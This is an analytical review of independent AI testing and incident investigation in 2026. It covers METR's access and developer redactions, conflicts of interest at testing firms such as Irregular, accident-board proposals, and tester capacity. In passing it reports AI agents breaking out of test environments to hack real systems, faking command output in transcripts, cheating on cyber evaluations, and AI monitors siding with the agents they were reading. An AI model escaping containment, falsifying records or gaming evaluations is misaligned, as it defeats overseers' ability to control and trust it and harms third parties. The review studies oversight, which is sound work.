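By the time this review appeared, Anthropic had announced, on 15 October, that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, an article on a Japanese news site, that the team has six people, with access to internal tools and systems almost equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also gave them office space and company hardware. According to the same article, Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis. Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to their terms before the announcement and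 expected different ones in future.

#### Deeper access and more redactions

The clearest test of deep access so far is a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR worked at the company for just over eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. That is nearly 140 person-days, compared with 18 at OpenAI's offices (three people for six days each). METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

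Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It could freely state its main conclusions about risk.

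In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it also thought, uncomfortably for Anthropic, that the models might already have crossed a threshold the company had set as an early warning.

The table compares four inquiries, three of which METR had completed by early December.

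| | Hugging Face incident, OpenAI | Four Claude incidents, Anthropic | Misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report | Speed of AI research at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Published August 2026 | Announced September 2026 | Published October 2026 | Published November 2026 |
| Length | Six days on the premises, in three visits | Eight weeks, extendable | A light review | Just over eleven weeks |
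| Scope | Seven agreed questions; OpenAI set the dates | All four incidents | One section of the report | How far AI speeds up the company's research |
| Evidence | Transcripts and messages supplied by OpenAI; nine researchers; no access to the main model | Transcripts from a wider period; staff free to share confidential information | The internal version of the report only | Internal data and about 15 interviews |
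| Developer's power over the text | Could redact non-public information | No published terms found | Could redact anything or veto publication; made no redactions | Could redact non-public information; removed most of the most informative evidence |
| METR's legal power to compel answers | None | None | None | None |

METR had the most access for the November study, and Anthropic's redactions to it were the heaviest in this small group of reports. This is to be expected because an assessor that learns more secrets has more to leave out. A developer can offer deep access partly because it knows it can keep the details from competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more with the November study than with the OpenAI report, although METR knew far more when it wrote the November study.

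Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, thinks this kind of trust is a poor basis for safety standards. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues in a personal capacity that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. Cotra therefore thinks it is too early to rely on private verification, and that the evidence should be public so others can argue about what it means.

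This seems right about the state of the science. A company's financial auditor can keep the books private because accountants broadly agree on how to read them, whereas METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. But Anthropic's reason for secrecy has some merit, because publishing a method that speeds up AI research could worsen the risk being studied. When evidence can't be public, a developer could show it to a second assessor, who might interpret it differently. Anthropic is already working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

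#### Smaller safeguards

Developers have an even larger role in the short summaries METR writes for system cards. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) drafted a summary of its tests, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR discloses this arrangement at the top of the summary. METR's right to refuse approval gives it some protection, but readers can't see what changed between the draft and the final version.

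An assessor can also protect itself against a developer that attaches a favourable review to a document the assessor never saw. In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users' work (METR, 2026). It had seen an unredacted version, and later a revised one that Anthropic hadn't yet published. METR promised to update its review if the public version differed in ways that affected its opinions.

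### Investigators with legal powers

Better contracts can give an assessor a wider scope, more evidence and a right to publish, but a developer that doesn't want an inquiry can refuse to sign them. Two experts quoted by the news site Common Dreams made this point about the Hugging Face incident. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined it had done so with OpenAI's consent, and no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate.

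They called for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony, employ people who can examine AI systems, and bring in outside experts such as METR. They compared the incident to a plane crash, though they accepted that it was less severe.

The Institute for Security and Technology reports that a group of state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, and that a House subcommittee on cybersecurity asked the company for a briefing. Senator Josh Hawley has opened an investigation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face*. These steps may preserve evidence and put pressure on the company, but a congressional office doesn't normally employ people who can work through a thousand transcripts.

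#### The accident-board model

The usual model for a body that combines legal powers with expertise is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents. The NTSB decides what to investigate within its legal mandate, can subpoena documents and testimony, and publishes its own conclusions. It can't fine anyone or write regulations, but it can make recommendations, which regulators and companies can reject.

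The NTSB still depends on the companies it investigates for technical knowledge. Engineers from the aircraft's manufacturer usually help gather the facts, much as OpenAI's researchers helped METR and Redwood. But they work under the board's direction, and the manufacturer can't redact the final report. A company also can't send lawyers to represent it in the fact-finding, whereas lawyers often lead investigations after data breaches.

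A similar board could have asked the questions that OpenAI barred METR and Redwood from asking. It could have extended the dates to the end of July, questioned the staff who let the evaluations resume after 5 July, and examined how the main model was trained. It might also have ordered OpenAI to make that model available for supervised tests. It would still have needed AI to read all the transcripts, but it could have chosen and paid for a model from a different developer.

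#### The case for voluntary access

One argument for voluntary access is its speed. METR and Redwood arrived at OpenAI eight days after the company disclosed the incident, while its own investigation was still under way, and they published four weeks later. The NTSB often takes a year or more to publish a final report. An AI model can be obsolete within months, so findings that arrive after a year may be of little use.

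The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the NTSB also publishes preliminary reports of the facts, usually within about a month of an accident. The August report on OpenAI is closer to a preliminary report than to a finding of cause. Congress would have to pass a law to create an AI accident board, which would then have to hire scarce specialists. When the next serious incident happens, outside investigators will probably still have only the access that the developer voluntarily grants.

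The more difficult objection is that developers would share less if investigators' findings could be used against them. The footnote by Wijk and colleagues is direct evidence that investigators take this possibility seriously. The concern also fits Wei and Heim's finding that few incident-reporting systems serve both learning and accountability. OpenAI went beyond its original agreement by twice inviting the investigators back and giving them a better set of transcripts, which it might not have done if it had expected a fine.

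This objection has less force against a body that can investigate without an invitation. A developer could refuse to volunteer anything and still have to hand over its transcripts. Investigators would lose the help that a subpoena can't secure, such as a researcher's candid guess about what went wrong, or an offer of data they didn't know existed. Developers might also stop disclosing incidents that nobody else had noticed. A plane crash is hard to hide, but a company may not notice that a model has broken into its systems. The law would therefore have to require developers to report incidents, or an AI accident board would mostly investigate those that were already public.

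In aviation, US law partly addresses the fear of self-incrimination by barring people who sue for damages from using the NTSB's accident reports as evidence, although they can use some of the facts its investigators gather. The same rule for AI would remove one reason for developers to resist an inquiry, but it would have the same drawback for victims as the legal protection that Woods and colleagues propose.

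Legal powers wouldn't give an AI board the settled methods that Cotra finds lacking. Air accident investigators can compare a new crash with decades of past ones, whereas an AI board would have to develop its methods while using them. It would probably need METR's staff or people like them. If the board hired them for an inquiry, the law would give them access, and they would have less reason to worry about whether the developer would invite them back. They would still have some, because METR would presumably want the same developer's cooperation in testing its next model.

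## Conflicts of interest when one firm holds several roles

A conflict of interest is a reason for an assessor to shade its findings. METR, for example, wants developers to remain willing to cooperate with it. Payment is the most familiar source of conflict, and an earlier role in the events being assessed is another. Independence concerns what an assessor is free to do, so a firm can have a conflict of interest without lacking independence, or the reverse. A firm whose contract lets it publish everything may still withhold findings to win its next contract. An unpaid assessor may have no reason to hold back but still need the developer's permission to publish.

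A conflict of interest could lead even an honest tester to give a client the benefit of the doubt without noticing. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites earlier research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

### The argument from payment

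In August 2026 Meta called Irregular "an independent testing company", in a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, although Meta is one of its clients. The argument for doubting such a firm's findings has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The developer chooses the firm and pays it.
2. The firm's later contracts depend on the developer's goodwill.
3. The findings leave room for judgement.
4. Nobody rechecks them.
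5. Therefore, the firm will understate the problems it finds.

Developers choose and pay the commercial firms. OpenAI promises that payment never depends on the results, but it still decides whom to hire next time. Government institutes and METR take no fee, so this conflict of interest doesn't apply to them in the same form.

Research on credit ratings supports the premise about later contracts. Strobl and Xia, whose study Duflo and colleagues cite, compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. Irregular probably depends more on each client than a large rating agency does, since only a few developers need its most advanced tests.

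However, the developers also depend on Irregular. Sundeep Bhimireddy, who leads the startup Von AI, described the firm as one of the few organisations with the skills for this work, according to 凤凰网科技's *美AI三巨头翻车牵出这家以色列小公司，它是谁、做错了什么？* (2026), which retells a CNBC report. If Nevo is right that no client left after the incidents, an unwelcome score probably wouldn't drive one away either. A displeased developer could still order fewer tests or run more in-house.

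Some findings leave the firm more room for judgement than others. Whether a model retrieved the hidden data is usually clear from the record. The firm has more discretion over which tasks to use, how many attempts to allow and how to interpret the results. When Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, it could report a success rate of 64% or 28% on the same scenarios, depending on how it counted, and it published both. Its conclusion that the model had crossed no new threshold required more judgement than either figure.

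Others sometimes recheck a security firm's results, but not reliably. Developers run their own evaluations, and government institutes test some of the same models, so a gross understatement might come to light. Anthropic's review of old transcripts found a fault that Irregular had missed, but Anthropic did the review only after the Hugging Face incident prompted it. Outsiders can't repeat most of Irregular's tests because they don't have the private tasks or the model without its safeguards.

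The four premises therefore hold to varying degrees for Irregular. Even if all of them were true, they would show only that a firm could please its client by slanting a result, and the conclusion also requires the developer to prefer good news.

### When the client wants bad news

A developer buying a security test often wants to hear about problems before launch, because a weakness does much less damage if a tester finds it then than if a criminal finds it later. The developer may also be blamed if it releases a model with too few safeguards. Such a client has reason to rehire the firm that finds the most problems, and a firm that never finds any will look incompetent.

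This reply works well for private tests of safeguards and products. The developer gains from a thorough search because it can fix any flaws before most people hear of them.

Trevor Koverko, a co-founder of the data company Sapien, said that developers have no legal duty to disclose test results but have a motive to publish some of them, to gain the initiative with lawmakers and regulators (凤凰网科技). A developer that publishes for this reason cares how the results look. It can still want an accurate private report, so the pressure to make the results look good may mostly affect the wording of the public summary.

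The reply is weakest when the result decides whether a model can be released. If a high score means a delay or expensive new protections, the developer loses money immediately, while the harm those measures prevent is uncertain and may fall on other people. The security team that ordered the test may want the truth, but the people responsible for the launch date may hope for a clean result. A firm that delivers its findings within three days, close to release, will feel more pressure to provide one than a firm that reports months ahead.

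A client's preferences can also push a score upwards. A developer selling a model to network defenders might welcome evidence that the model is unusually good at finding flaws. If payment biases a firm's findings, the bias should therefore be towards whatever the client wants, which is often but not always a low estimate of danger.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should pay an auditor comes from an experiment on factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996 the state has required highly polluting plants to commission an environmental audit every year. Each plant in the study hired and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

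The rules already included several safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could audit no more than 15 plants a year. A firm couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the audit reports were unreliable. Plants that reported a payment had paid auditors about 24,000 rupees on average, but the researchers estimated that auditing a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

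The researchers and the regulator tried a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They assigned 233 plants at random to the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
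- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to some plants under the old system. There, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that the plant met the pollution standard, and many of these were just below the limit. Under the new system, that share was 23 percentage points (about 80%) lower.

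Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest auditors. The plants responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

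The experiment has important limits. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they couldn't measure each one's effect separately. Auditors' readings rose when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but this evidence wasn't experimental. The trial lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the people rechecking the readings might eventually collude with auditors. In a typical year, about three in ten plants in each group filed no audit report.

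The comparison with AI is closest when a test result decides whether a model is released. A Gujarat plant wanted low readings because the regulator could fine it or close it down. The experiment is much less relevant to a developer that privately pays a firm to find flaws. The experiment also involved fairly blatant cheating, and nothing published about Irregular suggests that it invents scores or skips tests.

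AI testing would also be harder to organise in this way. In the first year 42 audit firms worked in the two regions, far more than can test a frontier model. The auditors and the colleges could measure the same pollutants with the same equipment, but AI assessors have no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is.

| Change in Gujarat | Possible equivalent in AI testing | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
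| Random choice of auditor | An outside body picks the assessor | Few firms qualify, and the developer must trust the chosen one with an unreleased model |
| Flat fee from a central pool | Developers pay into a fund that pays assessors | Costs vary widely between tests |
| Unannounced rechecks | A second assessor repeats a sample of runs with the same model and settings | The first firm must share its private tasks, and results vary between runs |
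| Bonus for accuracy | Higher pay when a recheck agrees | Two assessors may agree and both be wrong |

Rechecks look like the easiest of these changes to try, since the developer could keep its usual firm. However, Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes reinforce one another. If auditors still depended on plants for future work, they would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, and rechecks alone would be a weak incentive. A developer that adopted only rechecks therefore couldn't expect the same results.

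### METR's policy on fees and credits

METR avoids the problem of fees by refusing them, a policy Wijk and colleagues describe as standard. The policy lets it accept free credits for using a developer's models, such as the roughly $400,000 worth it used at OpenAI.

Credits create a weaker conflict than a fee because METR can't pay salaries with them. It spent these credits on analysing OpenAI's evidence, and it has no obvious financial reason to want more than its work requires.

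The credits are still a valuable gift. They were worth about $22,000 for each of the 18 person-days that the three investigators spent at OpenAI's offices. METR would struggle to fund many inquiries on that scale from donations, so it relies on the developer for computing as well as evidence.

Paying full price for the credits would reduce this reliance, but METR would then be giving its donors' money to the company it was investigating. A charitable or government fund could instead pay for computers to run an openly available model, or for access to another developer's model. OpenAI would have to allow its confidential transcripts onto those systems, and it might refuse on security grounds. For now, free credits with full disclosure seem a reasonable compromise.

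### Irregular reviews its own work

A firm that investigates its own mistake has a conflict of interest even if nobody pays it. Anthropic told Irregular about the three incidents on 27 July, and Irregular began investigating its own environment. It had to, because it held the logs and knew how it had built the network. But others then relied on its findings. When OpenAI described its own case on 4 August, it cited Irregular's investigation for part of what its model had done and for its statement that there was no known impact beyond the hacked website's own data. Irregular, whose error had opened the connection, was therefore also a main source on how much harm had followed.

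The two sides may also disagree about who was responsible. An unnamed person familiar with the matter said that the developers and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards, so they had different expectations (Sabin). Neither side is well placed to judge which of them should have prevented this mismatch.

Irregular published its account in mid-August. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes several security experts who found it inadequate. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained that it had no dates, no names of people responsible for the promised improvements and no criteria for verifying them. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," Woodward said. The post also used phrases such as "a handful" instead of giving the total number of incidents.

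Irregular wrote that it had no evidence of a breach of a customer's systems. Woodward thought this was probably true but potentially misleading, because the companies that the models hacked weren't Irregular's customers. Justin Elze of the consultancy TrustedSec was unimpressed by Irregular's explanation that monitoring these tests is difficult, because he thought a testing firm should solve that problem before selling its services.

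Some of the criticism goes too far. Irregular's post described the scenario in more detail than earlier disclosures and gave the firm's own upper limit for how often such incidents occur, although The Record wrote that it added nothing new. Irregular also wrote in the post that it had ensured affected third parties were told, although The Record reported that the firm didn't say whether they had been. Woodward's main complaint is still valid, because readers have to trust Irregular about both the upper limit and the third parties.

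UK AISI also reviewed its own failure, and did it better. In its report, it named the models, counted the incidents, said when they were detected and promised an independent review. This may have been easier because the institute has no customers or investors to reassure. Irregular said it would create an internal team to challenge its assumptions about security, but didn't mention an outside reviewer in its post. METR will examine some of the same events in its inquiry at Anthropic, but Anthropic arranged that inquiry, which is mainly about how Claude behaved.

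A rival testing firm would have the skills to inspect Irregular, but it could win business by being harsh, and it might equally be lenient because it runs similar risks. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matt Fredrikson, who runs the testing firm Gray Swan, suggested that even a company following every best practice would probably need new ones. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, was less forgiving and described blocking internet access during tests as "basic control measures". Two comments are too few to show a pattern, but they suggest that competitors won't always judge each other harshly.

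Irregular has become more direct since August. On 3 November its chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg that the firm had not configured the isolation controls for the tests and had corrected the problem that day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*. He presumably meant the day Irregular learned of the fault, since Claude had been reaching real systems through the open connection for months.

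### Four developers, four announcements

A firm that serves competing developers owes each of them confidentiality, which can conflict with telling its other clients, the public or the people harmed about a shared problem. The 2026 disclosures are an example of this conflict.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies its three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the three affected organisations |
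| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI about its case |
| 30 July | Anthropic goes public |
| 4 August | OpenAI goes public |
| 5 August | Meta confirms its case |
| 7 August | The Record reports that Irregular won't say whether other clients had the same problem |
| Mid-August | Irregular publishes its own account |
| 18 September | Google confirms its case |

Serving several developers clearly helped Irregular pass warnings between them. It could warn OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic because both were clients, and OpenAI says Irregular also told it about related incidents at other developers.

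The public waited much longer. In September an Irregular spokesperson said the firm had notified all "relevant labs" in late July, Sabin reported. Google confirmed its case only after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported it, 50 days after Anthropic's announcement. On 11 August Globes had named Google as a user of Irregular's services, so outsiders had reason to wonder about Google well before then.

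In August, Martin of The Record asked Irregular whether the three developers then known were the only ones affected. A spokesperson replied that the investigation was continuing and that the firm couldn't "go into further details". Given what Irregular said in September, it had already notified Google when it gave this reply. The spokesperson also said there were "no current open issues", but declined to clarify whether "issues" meant faulty settings or undisclosed incidents. Irregular didn't answer a follow-up question about whether it was looking for further incidents.

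Irregular, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also did not answer questions about whether any hacked organisation was considering legal action or whether law enforcement had contacted them. When The Record reported on the subject again later that month, none of the companies had said publicly whether they had informed regulators.

Irregular says in its post that it published after its clients "out of respect for their respective processes". This is sensible because a client may still be finding out what its model did, and a supplier that publishes first could get the facts wrong or break its contract. The hacked companies may also need time to secure their systems before anyone draws attention to them.

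Irregular's account of the timing is harder to accept. The post says it follows public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google didn't comment for another five weeks. Elsewhere, it says more cautiously that the timing allowed "some of the relevant parties" to finish. Irregular may have meant only the clients that had decided to disclose, but a reader in August would reasonably have concluded that every relevant customer had already commented.

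Irregular has so few large clients that publishing even a total, without names, might have identified the one that had not come forward. After three developers had done so, a total of four would have pointed strongly to Google. Irregular's duty to one client therefore prevented it from answering a simple question of public interest.

The order of disclosure also affected how people understood the events. Constantin notes that the press had reported them as separate breakouts at different companies, which suggested that several developers had independently lost control of their models. A shared fault at one supplier suggests poor supplier management instead. The way some of the models behaved once they were out makes that interpretation too simple, but readers needed to know about the shared supplier to judge for themselves.

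Seven weeks is shorter than the 90 days that security researchers often give a software maker to repair a flaw before they publish it. But those 90 days protect users while the flaw remains open, and Irregular says it had fixed its fault before Anthropic's announcement. Testing contracts could set a common date for everyone to disclose a shared incident, with an extension if a victim needs more time. The firm would then not have to choose between following a client's wishes and answering truthfully.

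Serving rivals can also discourage a firm from comparing them. Models from several developers attacked the same real website in the same scenario, so Irregular has unusually good evidence about which ones hesitated, stopped or carried on, but it has not published a comparison. Irregular says the incident reveals nothing notable about any specific model. That may be true of hacking ability, but some models may still have behaved more responsibly than others. A ranking would probably have displeased at least one client, and Irregular's statement avoids that risk.

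### Selling protection against the danger

A firm that tests AI systems and also sells protection for them has a reason to exaggerate the dangers it finds. Promptfoo, a startup whose software tests AI applications, links the two services closely. Its software scans for weaknesses and uses the findings to create or update rules that block attacks on the running application, according to the investment research site Sacra. This is convenient for customers, who get a fix that matches the problem, but each weakness found also gives them a reason to use more of the product.

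Irregular has a similar interest, since it advises developers on protecting their models as well as testing them. In its post on the incidents, it argues that what the evaluations uncovered "only further demonstrates the need for rigorous testing". The argument is fair, but Irregular sells these tests and had just run some of them badly. It also plans to write the white paper on running such tests securely. It has learned a good deal from its mistakes, and the paper would be worse without its help. But a testing firm benefits from standards it can already meet, so the paper would be more credible if victims, rival firms or government institutes helped write it.

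Irregular has shown little sign of exaggerating so far. In Calcalist's *We still have a lot to improve*, Nevo compares AI's ability in sophisticated attacks to that of the world's best researchers, but its ability in simpler matters to a child's. Irregular thinks this gap helps explain why AI systems don't yet routinely carry out attacks on their own. A firm trying to frighten customers would probably not have mentioned this weakness.

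A firm's temptation to exaggerate doesn't cancel its temptation to please a developer, because the two affect different findings. The firm might understate an ability that would delay a launch while overstating a weakness that its own product can fix.

### When a developer owns the tester

Ownership ties a testing company to a developer more closely than a contract does. OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March it was buying Promptfoo and would build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for companies that run AI agents. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reported that the terms were undisclosed. The deal was still subject to the usual closing conditions. In June OpenAI (2026) said it was winding down its Evals product and recommended that customers move to Promptfoo.

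Promptfoo had 23 employees when it announced the sale, and teams at more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies relied on its tools, according to Webster and D'Angelo's *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*. Promptfoo's founders promised to keep the software open source and to continue supporting models from many providers.

Promptfoo mostly serves companies that build products with AI, so buying it doesn't put OpenAI in charge of judging its own unreleased models. The conflict arises when those companies use Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with a competitor's. OpenAI could gain from tests that happen to favor its own models, or from slower support for other developers' models.

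Open-source code gives customers some protection. They can read the tests, change them and keep using an old version if they dislike a new one. But OpenAI would pay the staff who decide which tests to write next, and few customers have the time to check for subtle bias. A buyer choosing between models should therefore run at least some tests from another source. A buyer using Promptfoo only to find flaws in its own product has much less reason to worry.

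Google's purchase of Wiz, agreed in 2025, may matter more for frontier testing. Wiz has been developing tests similar to Irregular's, and its chief executive is also one of Irregular's investors. Other developers would probably hesitate to give an unreleased model to a company Google owns. Anthropic's criteria for independent evaluators would also rule out a developer's subsidiary evaluating its parent, because the subsidiary depends on the parent financially.

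### Remedies from financial auditing

Financial auditors have faced the same problem for much longer, because companies usually choose and pay the firms that check their accounts. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 limits the other services that an auditor can sell to a company it audits, and the Securities and Exchange Commission added rules on restricting and disclosing non-audit work in 2003 (Duflo and colleagues).

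A similar ban in AI would stop a firm from both testing a model and selling its developer protection for it. This would remove the firm's most direct reason to exaggerate. It would also separate the people who find a weakness from those who know how to fix it, and could leave developers with even fewer suppliers. A narrower rule might let a firm do both kinds of work but bar it from publishing a verdict on protections it had designed. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI kept some roles apart without any such rule, using CrowdStrike as an adviser and METR and Redwood as assessors.

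Mandatory rotation forces a company to change auditors after a fixed period. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of it before the 2002 Act, but Congress left it out. Gujarat already required rotation through its three-year limit, and 29% of the readings were still false. Changing auditors evidently does little when the plant can choose another lenient one.

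Rotation would be expensive in AI testing, because a new firm would have to learn the developer's systems and rerun older models for comparison. Duflo and colleagues expect a similar problem with complex financial audits and suggest keeping auditors for more than a year. A developer could instead keep its main firm and pay a second one to repeat part of the work each year, which would check the results without making the developer start again.

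Paying auditors from a common pool is the most far-reaching reform, because an auditor's income no longer depends on the client's satisfaction. It is also the least tested in finance. A 2008 agreement with New York's attorney general introduced a milder reform, requiring credit rating agencies to collect their fees upfront. As of their 2013 study, Duflo and colleagues knew of no market in which the audited company didn't hire its auditor directly.

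A funding pool for AI testing would have to raise most of its money from a few large developers, who could threaten to leave if they disliked its choices. Compulsory contributions would solve this, but they would require binding auditor rules, which are still only proposals. Even then, assessors would need the developer's help to run the model and interpret its behaviour. METR already works without a fee and still needs this help.

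## How much work the existing firms can do

A common fund would change who pays assessors but wouldn't increase their number. The amount of testing they can do is limited by the number of skilled people, the time available before a release, access to computing power, and the supply of tests still hard enough to distinguish one model from the next. Developers could ease some of these limits within weeks, but others would take years.

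### Skilled people

Irregular had 50 employees in September 2026, Globes reported, and presumably not all of them test models. UK AISI is larger and lists more than 100 technical staff, besides its policy, operations and strategy teams. Its American counterpart, CAISI, has less than a third of AISI's staff and about a sixth of its funding, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. That suggests CAISI has no more than about 40 people. No figure for METR's total staff was found, but it has assigned six people to Anthropic alone.

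These groups have many models to test. Even a partial count of major models released in 2026 comes to 13:

- OpenAI's GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra;
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Fable 5;
- Meta's Muse Spark 1.1;
- the Chinese models Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The list leaves out Google's models and several later versions of Claude, but already amounts to more than one a month. For comparison, AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, covering chemistry and biology as well as hacking.

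Hiring is difficult even for a well-funded institute. AISI staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies to work there, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026, reprinted from the New York Times).

CAISI has less money and a growing workload. Its funding for the year is about $15 million, a third of it from a loan, and Transformer reports that a House bill would raise this only to $20 million. The White House had already given it 17 tasks, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*. NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had agreed in May 2026 to test models from three more companies.

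Governments can save some effort by working together. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was a joint project. Kimi K3 was easy to share because anyone can download it, but sharing an unreleased model would require the developer's permission.

### Time before release

Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. If testing one release for one client produces 5,000 transcripts, and a person needs 15 minutes to read each one, reading them all would take 1,250 hours. That would occupy about 52 people for three eight-hour days, which is slightly more than Irregular's entire staff.

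Both numbers are assumptions, since Irregular hasn't published an exact count of runs or a reading time. Fifteen minutes is probably too short for the most important transcripts, because the runs in which Claude reached real systems involved 10 to 34 hours of active work.

The calculation also assumes that every transcript is ready on the first morning, but a hard test can use up most of the time. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, took a median of 42.6 hours to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network built by UK AISI. A firm with a 48-hour deadline would have had less than six hours left to read a typical run, and some runs would probably still have been going.

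According to Constantin, UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra for four days before its release, from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI launched the model in the middle of the month, and the institute published its results on 1 December, so outsiders waited about two weeks for independent evidence. The danger was already public, because OpenAI had given the model its highest rating for cyber risk at launch.

Some work can be done quickly. The Star reports that a UK AISI team got past the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours.

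### AI readers and their errors

Firms use AI to read transcripts because they don't have enough people. METR and Redwood had the same problem at OpenAI. Reading their roughly 1,300 transcripts at 15 minutes each would have taken about 325 hours, but three people working eight-hour days had 144 hours during their six days on site.

The table shows how different approaches would change the work in the example of 5,000 transcripts. The shares that the AI flags are hypothetical.

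| Approach | Transcripts a person reads | Hours | People needed for three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything, 15 minutes each | 5,000 | 1,250 | 52 |
| Read everything, one hour each | 5,000 | 5,000 | 208 |
| Read a random 5%, 15 minutes each | 250 | 63 | 3 |
| AI flags 1%, 15 minutes each | 50 | 13 | 1 |
| AI flags 20%, 15 minutes each | 1,000 | 250 | 10 or 11 |

Random sampling takes little work but often misses rare events. If one of the 5,000 transcripts contained a break-in, a 5% sample would have a 5% chance of including it. An AI reader can do much better if it recognises the break-in and doesn't flag too many other transcripts. In hacking tests it may well flag too many, as Irregular says most existing classifiers do.

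No measured error rate for AI readers of these transcripts was known by early December 2026. But two known errors, one by GPT-5.6 Sol at OpenAI and one by an Anthropic monitor, happened because the AI readers accepted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts they read.

The transcript may also be wrong. In a summary of the inquiry at OpenAI, Greenblatt of Redwood reports that agents deliberately faked the output of commands in more than 7% of the transcripts. The fakes were all tests that a reader could easily notice, and the investigators saw no successful edits to the original records. But a more careful fake could mislead both human and AI readers, so a firm should also compare transcripts with network logs that the model can't alter.

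People also need to check how a model got its score. UK AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It has since released Transect, a free tool that helps evaluators decide which parts of a run to examine closely and check their interpretation against the transcript. A firm that uses an AI to read transcripts could test it by hiding some known bad transcripts among the real ones and counting how many it finds.

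### Computing access

A model often does better when it can work for longer, so an assessor with a small computing budget may underestimate it. UK AISI and Irregular jointly found that evaluators need large token budgets to measure what recent models can do. UK AISI also found that raising the token budget changes how fast AI appears to be improving. It warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

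A few long runs cost little, but thousands would be expensive. Constantin gives a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra to break into Zero Energy and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At those prices, a dozen runs with the newer model would cost roughly $2,000, and 5,000 runs would cost $840,000, or more than $2.1 million with GPT-6 Astra. Most of Irregular's simulations are presumably much shorter, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to its usual bill.

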